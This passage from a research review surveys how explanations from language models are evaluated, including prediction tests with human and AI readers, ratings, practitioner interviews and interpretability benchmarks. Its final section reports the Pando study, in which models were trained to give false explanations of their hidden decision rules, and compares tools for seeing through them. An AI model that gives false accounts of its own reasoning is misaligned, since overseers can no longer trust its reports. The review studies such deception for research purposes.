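| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

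A separate program found the influential text by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Pasting the most influential sentence into a stiffly worded template helped far more than having a language model turn the evidence into fluent prose.

The chain of thought probably did so well partly because it revealed answers to follow-up questions. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought had already stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Chen and colleagues, whose follow-up questions didn't share a passage, had found no clear difference between chains of thought and explanations written afterwards.

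Free text is harder to score because people can't be expected to predict a whole summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small claims, such as "the summary should include the key event". Human annotators checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's outputs for new inputs matched the claims. About 81% to 89% matched for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

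The news result is less impressive than it looks because almost any summary includes the key event, and this study had no control condition either. The medical result is uncertain because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and the annotators judged that it split only 57% of the medical ones correctly.

### Results with people

Evidence that explanations help people is much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and AI readers, but the study had about 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

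The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the follow-up changed only one word, such as "all" to "some", and 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original.

The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but misled participants when they included a vivid detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and reasonably but wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

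People also misjudge which steps in a chain of thought influence later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants which step had influenced a later one, then compared their answers with the measured effects of changing a step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was still right only 42% of the time.

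### When an AI reader ignores the explanation

Most of the recent numbers come from AI readers because they are cheaper than human participants. In the study with 28 people, the weaker of two AI readers gained about 30 points from explanations and the stronger about 15, compared with 2 for people. The AI readers could decline to predict, so part of the weaker reader's gain may come from making predictions more often. The scoring seems to have counted declining as a miss, since on one kind of question the weaker reader got only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

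The AI readers were also poor substitutes for the human participants. On the questions people answered, AI and human predictions matched about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their annotators had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied.

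Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem. They had AI readers predict the outputs of small classifiers that sort texts, for example by the profession in a biography or the emotion in a comment. They chose test items so that each classifier had got half of them wrong. A reader who ignores the classifier and always gives the true label therefore scores 50%.

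AI readers who saw only the task description and category names, and nothing about the classifier, scored above 70% on several datasets. To score that high, they had to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They seem to have solved the task themselves and happened to find the same items confusing.

Explanations then added little, even when their quality differed greatly. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet the readers' average scores were identical.

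An earlier remedy was to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the reader had to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues got around this by writing "explanations" that merely named the category behind each label, and these outscored every real explanation method. They recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden labels, along with more cases where the model errs and tasks that the reader can't easily solve alone.

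Their readers were small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. The control condition in Mayne and colleagues' study avoids part of the problem, because a shortcut that works without the explanation doesn't count towards the gain. But a small gain could still mean that the explanation was poor or that the reader didn't use it.

### Explaining a task and explaining a decision

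An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the particular model that wrote it. For example, an explanation of which symptoms point to heart disease will help a reader predict the answers of almost any competent model.

To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For Claude 4.5 models, the gains were 30.2% and 28%.

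Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models can report something about themselves that an outsider can't. The difference is statistically clear but small. An outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain seems to come from explaining the task. Hong and Roth's reading test gave a similar result. Llama's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers.

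Some researchers want explanations of the task rather than of the model. In a talk summarised in the seminar report *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defines an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Such an argument is useful because a reader can check each fact and inference and find the one that is wrong, but checking it doesn't reveal why the model gave the answer.

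### Three studies that collected ratings

A simpler way to evaluate explanations is to ask people to rate them. Three studies did this with explanations from proprietary models. In all three, the models explained a task or another system's output, so the ratings don't measure how well a language model explains its own decisions.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues used conversations about two prediction programs, one for loans and one for diabetes risk. Nine experts and 11 lay people used ratings from 1 to 5 to compare the original answers, which came from fixed templates, with new ones by an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o).

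| | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay people, template | Lay people, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and lay people both preferred the model's writing to the templates, but experts rated it clearly less correct. Lay people rated it slightly more correct, though that difference could be due to chance.

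The experts had good reason to object in at least one area. Some answers described a chart showing how much each fact about a person raised or lowered the prediction, and the model sometimes got the direction wrong. Experts rated those answers 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Lay people rated the same answers 3.29 and still tended to prefer them to the templates.

The other correctness scores are less reliable, because raters hardly agreed on which answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people, even among the three most consistent raters in each group. Agreement on coherence was close to 0.5.

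Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate 20 short explanations by GPT-4.1. Each explained why two similar inputs led a program to behave differently, for instance why an email address with a single dot is valid but one with two dots in a row is not. The participants didn't know that a language model had written the explanations. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative. The study had no human-written or template explanations for comparison, so it is hard to say whether these ratings are good.

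*Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, a master's thesis by Andersson and Wang (2026), compares 240 explanations from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models explained what pieces of Python code do and how to classify software requirements. Their explanations were often close in meaning, and no model was consistently better. Survey participants and an AI judge rated a small selection of explanation pairs and did not always agree, so replacing the participants with the judge could have changed some of the results.

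### What ratings can and can't measure

Ratings are the most direct way to find out whether an explanation is clear, since only readers know whether they could follow it. Raters can also catch errors if they can check the content. One explanation that Akbarova and colleagues tested contained a hallucination about dates, and the professionals rated it lower for correctness and usefulness. Prediction experiments can miss such errors, because a false statement about dates may still help someone predict what the model will do.

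There is fairly strong evidence for the objection that ratings reward fluency. Feustel and colleagues' participants often cited tone and clarity as reasons for preferring the model's answers, even when those answers contained mistakes. The study exaggerates the effect, because some of the templates it compared with the model's answers were technical and badly worded. Chen and colleagues directly tested whether ratings track prediction. People rated explanations for factual correctness and coherence, and the correlation between those ratings and the accuracy of the resulting predictions was about 0.02. Disagreement among raters can't account for this, since their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38.

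Training a model to write explanations that people rate highly may therefore make its explanations more convincing without making the model easier to predict.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend asking readers how well they think they understand a system and also testing whether they do, because a gap between perceived and actual understanding can lead people to rely on the system too much. Hong and Roth found such a gap in a study with 28 people, where explanations raised participants' confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but barely changed their accuracy.

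## Usefulness in practice, studied through interviews

Researchers interview people such as engineers and compliance officers to learn whether they would use an explanation at work, or what they would rather have. Experiments with readers don't answer these questions, because they test whether an explanation helps with a task that the researcher chose. The interviews are often semi-structured, which means that every participant gets the same main questions, but the interviewer can change the order and follow up on an interesting answer.

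### From recruitment to findings

Researchers first decide who counts as an expert, then look for people through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals. Most people they approach don't take part. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* contacted 94 people and interviewed 15. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people but dropped two doctoral students who had too little industry experience.

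The next step is to write a question guide, usually after reading earlier research. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) includes its full guide. The questions start with the participant's job and what "explainability" means to them, then cover the EU AI Act and the obstacles to complying with it, and end with whom else to interview. The wording of questions can influence the results. One question in this guide is whether any of the Act's explainability requirements are unclear, so it isn't surprising that participants complained about vagueness.

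Researchers then transcribe the recordings and code them. A code is a short label for what a passage says, and a theme is a group of related codes. Suppose a product manager says, "The system card was two hundred pages and had nothing on German, so I just ran fifty of our own emails through the model." A researcher might give this answer two codes, "information missing" and "tests the model instead". If other participants describe asking colleagues or switching to another model, the researcher can group the codes into a theme, "workarounds for missing documentation". The researchers might then report that 9 of 14 participants used workarounds because the documents didn't cover their use of the model.

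That finding concerns what people report. The card may well have a paragraph on German that the manager missed.

A second researcher might have coded the same answer "document too long". To see how much the codes depend on the coder, two people can code the same answers separately and compare. The percentage of matching decisions is a flattering measure, because most codes don't apply to most answers and the coders agree easily on those. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

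$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is how often the coders disagreed and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders check 100 answers for one code. Both apply it to the same 4 answers, each applies it to 2 more that the other leaves out, and neither applies it to the remaining 92. They agree on 96% of the answers, so *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.04. They used the code in 12 of their 200 decisions, and two decisions drawn at random from those 200 would differ about 11.3% of the time, so *D*<sub>e</sub> is about 0.113. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.113, or about 0.65, which is just under 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions.

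In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used this method on 614 written survey answers. Agreement between the two coders ranged from 96.7% to 100%, with alphas from 0.678 to 1. The team calculated these figures after the coders had settled on a shared list of codes, which makes agreement easier.

Many interview studies report no such figure. In the study by Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues, the first author oversaw the coding and the others reviewed it. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports that the researchers resolved differences by discussion, and states that nobody should expect another researcher to produce the same codes, because the researcher's own judgement is part of the method. This approach is reasonable for discovering what problems exist, but it makes the number of participants under each code less meaningful.

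Researchers are supposed to stop interviewing at saturation, the point where new interviews add no new themes. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports reaching it at 15 interviews, and Dhaini and colleagues at eight. In both cases, however, the researchers interviewed everyone who had agreed to take part, so they may have stopped because they ran out of volunteers. Eight is also very few for a group with jobs as varied as legal researcher, data engineer, chief executive and account executive.

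### Four studies of practitioners

The oldest of the four main studies, *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), is from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser. It combined a survey with interviews.

| Study | Participants | Questions | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky | 59 builders: 52 surveyed, 7 interviewed | Motives, tools, trust in explanations | AI in general |
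| Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues | 14 practitioners from 11 companies, 9 of them German | Definitions, practices, challenges, trade-offs | Machine learning in general |
| *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* | 15 people from companies and universities in 9 countries | Motives, methods, satisfaction, challenges | Language processing, mostly classifiers |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 8 legal, compliance and technical experts in Europe | Explainability under the EU AI Act | AI in general, with two questions on large language models |

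In interviews by Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues, 10 of the 14 interviewees mentioned difficulty explaining a system to people without technical training, the most common problem raised. Seven mentioned the lack of a standard approach. For technical colleagues, some used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. They had no standard method for end users.

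Nine participants saw a conflict between explaining a system and keeping it secure or private. One had worked on detecting fraudulent car insurance claims. A detailed account of why the system flagged a claim would help an honest customer contest the decision, but would also help a fraudster write a better claim.

SHAP and LIME were also the most popular methods in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Eleven of the 15 participants found their current methods insufficient for their goals. They wanted explanations that were faithful and easy to understand, but had trouble judging whether they were getting them. One reason was that, like researchers who test faithfulness, they had no correct explanations for comparison.

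The experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed worried about the effects of the EU AI Act. The Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, but participants said it doesn't specify what would meet this requirement. Several expected companies to give superficial explanations that satisfy auditors without helping anyone. They recommended separate rules for each industry, and supervised trials in which companies could test their approach before the rules applied in full.

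Of the 19 Mozilla respondents who answered a question about trust in explanation tools, none fully trusted the tools' explanations and 63% distrusted them outright. All the respondents worked on transparency, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the distrust. They did this work mainly to debug models and make them more accurate. Legal compliance was among the least common motives. One interviewee's managers would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Participants also reported that experts in other fields, such as medicine, often don't admit that they can't follow an explanation, so developers never hear about the problem.

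These studies contain little about large language models. The participants in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* worked mostly on programs that sort text, for example to detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs, and they described large language models as too big for their usual methods. Dhaini and colleagues don't separately report the answers to their two questions about such models. Mozilla published its report in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the dissatisfaction therefore concerns methods like SHAP, and it doesn't show whether practitioners find chains of thought or self-explanations useful.

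### Interviews about language models

More recent interviews deal with language models directly. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task and exchange messages. As developers, the employees wanted to see what information each agent had when it made a decision, which tool it chose and why. They thought a clear statement of what the system can't do would help users more than a view of its workings.

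The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant thought transparency was crucial for businesses to trust these systems in the long term, but said new customers first want proof that a system works. Developers therefore have little reason to build in transparency early. Another participant said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer science researchers about how they choose language models. The researchers trusted their peers most, then independent companies, and the model's developer least, because they regarded its claims as advertising. They also doubted the public leaderboards that rank models, but kept using them. A longer system card may not change much for people like these, since the developer writes it.

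### Why documents go unread

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Only 32% of end users had heard of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. The results for system cards were similar. End users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

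Other readers look for documentation and find it incomplete. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. When information was missing, users searched other sites, asked the community, ran small tests or gave up on the model. One user kept poorly documented models out of production and used them only as a baseline for experiments.

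The two groups also disagreed about where information belongs. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in the README file, the introductory text that comes with a model, while the largest group of users (37.7%) expected them in the model card. Ajibode and colleagues regard this as a systematic mismatch, but it may be partly a difference in vocabulary, because Hugging Face displays a model's README file as its model card. An interviewer could have cleared this up with a follow-up question, which a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow.

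### Proprietary and open models

None of these studies directly compares users of proprietary models with users of open ones, but some differences are visible. Publishers of downloadable models blamed incomplete documentation mainly on lack of time. About two-thirds said it was often or always a factor, compared with about 13% for competition. Large companies with proprietary models give nearly the opposite explanation. Anthropic, for example, told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that everything it withheld was proprietary. A ten-minute template might therefore get more information from publishers of downloadable models but hardly any from these companies.

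*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a company that must explain its product's decisions but built the product on another company's model. It can't probe that model as it would its own, so it has to base its explanation on whatever the supplier provides, and errors can build up along the supply chain. Access to the weights removes part of this problem. One participant interviewed by Naik and colleagues equated transparency with open models and code that others could run to reproduce a result.

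However, proprietary models are easier to start using. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) acknowledges that running an open-weight model can take a lot of computing power and expertise, though shared software and cheap hosting services help. A small firm without engineers may have no practical use for the extra access.

### Are small samples worthless?

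Groups of 8 or 14 people, many of them found through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent an industry, so these interviews can't show how common a view is. If the 15 participants in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share who were dissatisfied would run from about 48% to 89%. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the study can't establish whether dissatisfaction is the norm.

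But interviews are mainly for finding out which problems exist, and a small sample is much better at that. If a share *p* of practitioners has a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants has it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of practitioners with the problem | Chance it turns up in 8 interviews | Chance it turns up in 14 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
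| 5% | 34% | 51% |

Fourteen interviews will probably reveal any common problem and miss about half of the rare ones. This estimate assumes random selection and participants who mention every problem they have, so the real chances of finding a problem are probably lower. A team that recruits only through its own network could miss a problem that is common elsewhere.

A single good interview can also disprove a general claim. If a company argues that customers can judge its model because the system card is public, one customer who read the card and still had to test the model herself is a counterexample. She can also explain what the card was missing, which a percentage would not show.

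Participants in Germany, in an international group of language specialists and in Mozilla's survey all complained that explanation methods did not serve the people who needed them. This agreement makes the complaint somewhat more credible, but the results are not fully independent, because Dhaini and Kasneci worked on both 2025 studies and participants may have read the same critical papers.

Surveys can estimate how common a problem is, but a larger sample isn't necessarily representative. Ajibode and colleagues invited 1,838 users and received 95 responses, and people with strong feelings about documentation were probably more likely to answer. AI interviewers may eventually make large interview studies affordable. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), a small open-weight model interviewed people by text chat and got answers that were as relevant as those given to non-expert human interviewers,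 and not detectably less specific.

Interviews can't establish whether an explanation is true, however many people take part. Four of the 15 language specialists were satisfied with their methods, but that doesn't show the methods are faithful. Rating experiments have the same limit, since people often prefer fluent explanations that contain mistakes. Participants can also be wrong about technical matters. Half of those whom Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues interviewed said that making a model more explainable tends to reduce its accuracy. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky argue that simple, interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones, and cite a tool for predicting reoffending as an example. Settling the question requires testing both kinds of model on the same task, and the answer will differ from task to task.

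### What different audiences ask to know

The three groups that Smith and colleagues surveyed largely agreed on what transparency is for. In each group, accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns about using AI tools. But 53% of builders said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of end users. End users also reported that less of the information they wanted was available. The survey recorded what people believed about the tools they used, so some of this information may have been available without their noticing.

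What people want also depends on the situation. The share of end users who put the system's limits among the three most useful things to know was 12% when they considered a low-stakes question and 44% when they considered a question about health.

| Audience | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Developers | What did the model know at this step? Where did the error start? |
| People choosing a model to build on | How large is it? Does it perform as claimed? May we use it commercially? |
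| End users | What are the sources? How certain is the answer? What happens to my data? |
| Policymakers | What was in the training data? Has anyone independent checked the model? |
| Auditors | Can we see the logs, code and training details, and test the model ourselves? |
| People affected by a decision | Why is this system in use? What will it do to me? Who is responsible? |

The auditors' row is the least certain, because it rests on few interviews. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) included four practitioners, one of whom classifies how severe reported failures are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside assessment, argues that auditors may need a model's internals, training data, source code and internal documents to answer high-stakes questions. Developers decide how much of this auditors get. Field studies cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026)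 report that auditors also lack shared standards, tools and legal protection.

In the opinion piece *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that benchmark scores may be useful to researchers and customers but mean little to investors, who need to know where a company's risks lie and who is responsible for them. Both have a professional interest in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations for disclosing such information and is a client of Allison-Hope's.

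Affected people's needs differ most from what developers expect. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in German, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. The interviews covered a system that predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work and a wristband that detects falls, neither of which is a language model. Each participant had half an hour to ask a researcher about one system before voting on whether to adopt it.

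The team compared the participants' questions with an existing list drawn from AI developers and designers. The list already included most of the questions about training data and how the system works, but none of those about its context and use, such as what it is for, how people could misuse it and what happens after it is introduced. Participants who saw high risks asked more about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operates.

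One explanation can't easily serve all these audiences. Naik and colleagues note that the detail developers need can overwhelm users, while a summary simple enough for users can leave out what an auditor has to check. A bank's engineers might want to know which words in a loan application changed the model's recommendation. The applicant might want to know that too, but she wouldn't learn from it whether anyone at the bank can overrule the model.

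## Internal explanations, and tests that need the model's weights

An internal explanation attributes a model's output to particular input words, features inside the network or connections between its parts. A bank's engineers would need one to find out which words in a loan application changed the model's recommendation. The evidence comes from calculations and experiments on the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's own description of how it reached the output.

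As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as a missed payment. A circuit is a set of the model's parts and connections that together perform a task. Researchers test a claim about any of these with an intervention. They change only that activation, feature or circuit, run the model again and check whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

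### Deleting the important words

An attribution method gives each input word a score for its influence on the output. Some methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Computing gradients requires the model's weights. LIME and SHAP, which many practitioners use, change the input and rerun the model many times, so they need only its output probabilities.

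DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for checking such explanations in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that highlight part of a text. Let *x* be the whole text, *r* the highlighted words, *y* the model's original answer and *p* the probability the model gives that answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid r)$$

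Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when a researcher deletes the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the drop when the researcher keeps only those words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) states that a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the words are sufficient.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and the explanation highlights "missed two payments". The probabilities are invented.

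| Text the model sees | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| The applicant missed two payments last year and has a steady job | 0.90 |
| The applicant last year and has a steady job | 0.30 |
| missed two payments | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the explanation scores well on both. If the application also mentioned a bankruptcy, deleting the missed payments might barely change the answer. Comprehensiveness would then be close to 0, even though the missed payments alone would be enough for a refusal.

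The main objection to these scores is that deleting words can also break the grammar. The model saw few sentences like "The applicant last year and has a steady job" (second row of the table) in training, so some of the drop from 0.90 to 0.30 may come from the broken grammar rather than the missing information. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, avoids full deletion for this kind of reason. It uses "soft" versions of both scores, which randomly blank out part of the numbers representing each word, depending on the word's importance. This should be less disruptive, but the input is still artificial.

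A model can even be made to respond differently to whole and cut-up texts, which can inflate an explanation's score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes doing this by adding a detector that distinguishes the two kinds of text. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's accuracy on the real task stayed the same, and the random words were no better as an explanation.

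Deletion scores can also conflict. Another common score is the share of important words a researcher must delete before the answer flips, where a lower share is better. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding by Chan and colleagues that the explanations that do best on this score may have the worst sufficiency.

### Agreement, robustness, consistency and contrastivity

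Deletion isn't the only way to score attributions. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, compared five methods on film reviews and tweets, using four scores:

- **Human-reasoning agreement:** whether the top-ranked words match those that three machine-learning experts marked as important.
- **Robustness:** how much the word scores change after a small edit to the text, such as a synonym. Lower is better.
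- **Consistency:** whether two copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, have similar explanations when their attention is similar. Attention is how heavily a model draws on each word as it processes the others.
- **Contrastivity:** how different the important words are for different answers, such as "positive" and "negative".

The results below are for the largest of the five models, on film reviews.

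| Method | Agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Attention visualisation | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

LIME ranks first if all four scores count equally. The paper reports combined scores of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients and 0.68 for layer-wise relevance propagation, but its own formula gives 0.57 and 0.55.

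A bigger problem is that none of the four scores directly measures faithfulness. Agreement with experts measures plausibility, and *ERASER* warns that such agreement can't establish whether the model relied on the marked words. If a model judges films by their directors' names, a faithful explanation will disagree with the experts. Consistency favours attention visualisation almost by definition, because it compares explanations with attention, and that method's explanations are attention. The method's near-zero contrastivity suggests that it highlights much the same words whatever the answer.

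The models also differ from today's chatbots. They belong to the older BERT family, have at most 1.5 billion weights, and were used here only to sort texts into categories. It is much less clear how to apply these scores to a two-page answer, which has no single probability to track.

The choice of method depends on which property someone cares about. When Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues tested eight methods on film reviews, DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients on simplicity and SHAP on plausibility.

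### Replacing activity inside the network

Word scores don't show what happens between the input and the output. To find out, researchers can switch off an internal component, for example by setting its activations to zero. But, like deleting words, this may put the network in a state it is never normally in. A common alternative is activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from a run on a different, carefully chosen input.

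A model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on a version with the names changed, copies one component's activations from that run into the original run, and checks whether the model still predicts "Mary". If it doesn't, the component carried information that the prediction depended on.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use this technique to compare methods for finding circuits. They keep the proposed circuit intact, patch everything outside it, and compute:

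$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer for the altered input. *N* is the full network, *C* is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. If *m* is 5 for *N*, 4 for *C* and 1 for ∅, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so the circuit accounts for three-quarters of the behaviour.

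A circuit that includes the whole network would always score 1, so the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A method's final score is its average distance from perfect faithfulness across those sizes, so 0 is best. The tasks were arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions, and completing sentences like the one about Mary. The four main models were open-weight and had up to 8 billion weights.

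Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Mary task but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a circuit they knew in advance. The same method scored 0.71 at telling that circuit's connections from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour well without exactly matching the one the model uses.

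### Looking for the carried one

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find a particular concept. People who add 17 and 25 carry a one from the units to the tens, and a model might do the same. To test this, a researcher copies the features that supposedly hold the carried digit from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If those features do hold the carried digit, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32.

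The model's answer mostly didn't change as predicted. In Llama 3.1, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer, and in Gemma 2 the results were at chance. The methods were better at locating the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions, with best results between 91% and 100% on three models.

Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features were no better than the raw activation values for locating concepts. Newer methods have since improved on the original results in both halves of the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

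The arithmetic failure is hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the carried digit, or the models may add numbers without using one. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a known behaviour into a model and checking whether a method recovers it.

### Recovering behaviours that researchers trained in

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A model might decide whether to buy a car based on its colour and horsepower, and ignore the other eight facts in the description. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false rule based on unrelated facts, and some to give no explanation.

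An AI investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then guessed the rule behind the decisions. Another model used the guessed rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about 2 percentage points.

| What the investigator saw besides ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
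|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's self-explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking a model to explain itself works at least as well as any internal tool when its explanations are truthful. When they are false, asking is worse than not asking, while relevance patching still adds almost 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing provided no reliable benefit in any group.

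Zhong and colleagues looked into why and found that the scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the rule. The scores from the logit lens, a tool that translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words, depended far more on which fact it was. Such a tool can show that the model represents the car's colour without showing whether colour affected the decision.

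The task was easier than real audits because the facts were labelled and each rule used at most four of them. Even so, every method got only 57% to 61% right on four-fact rules, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

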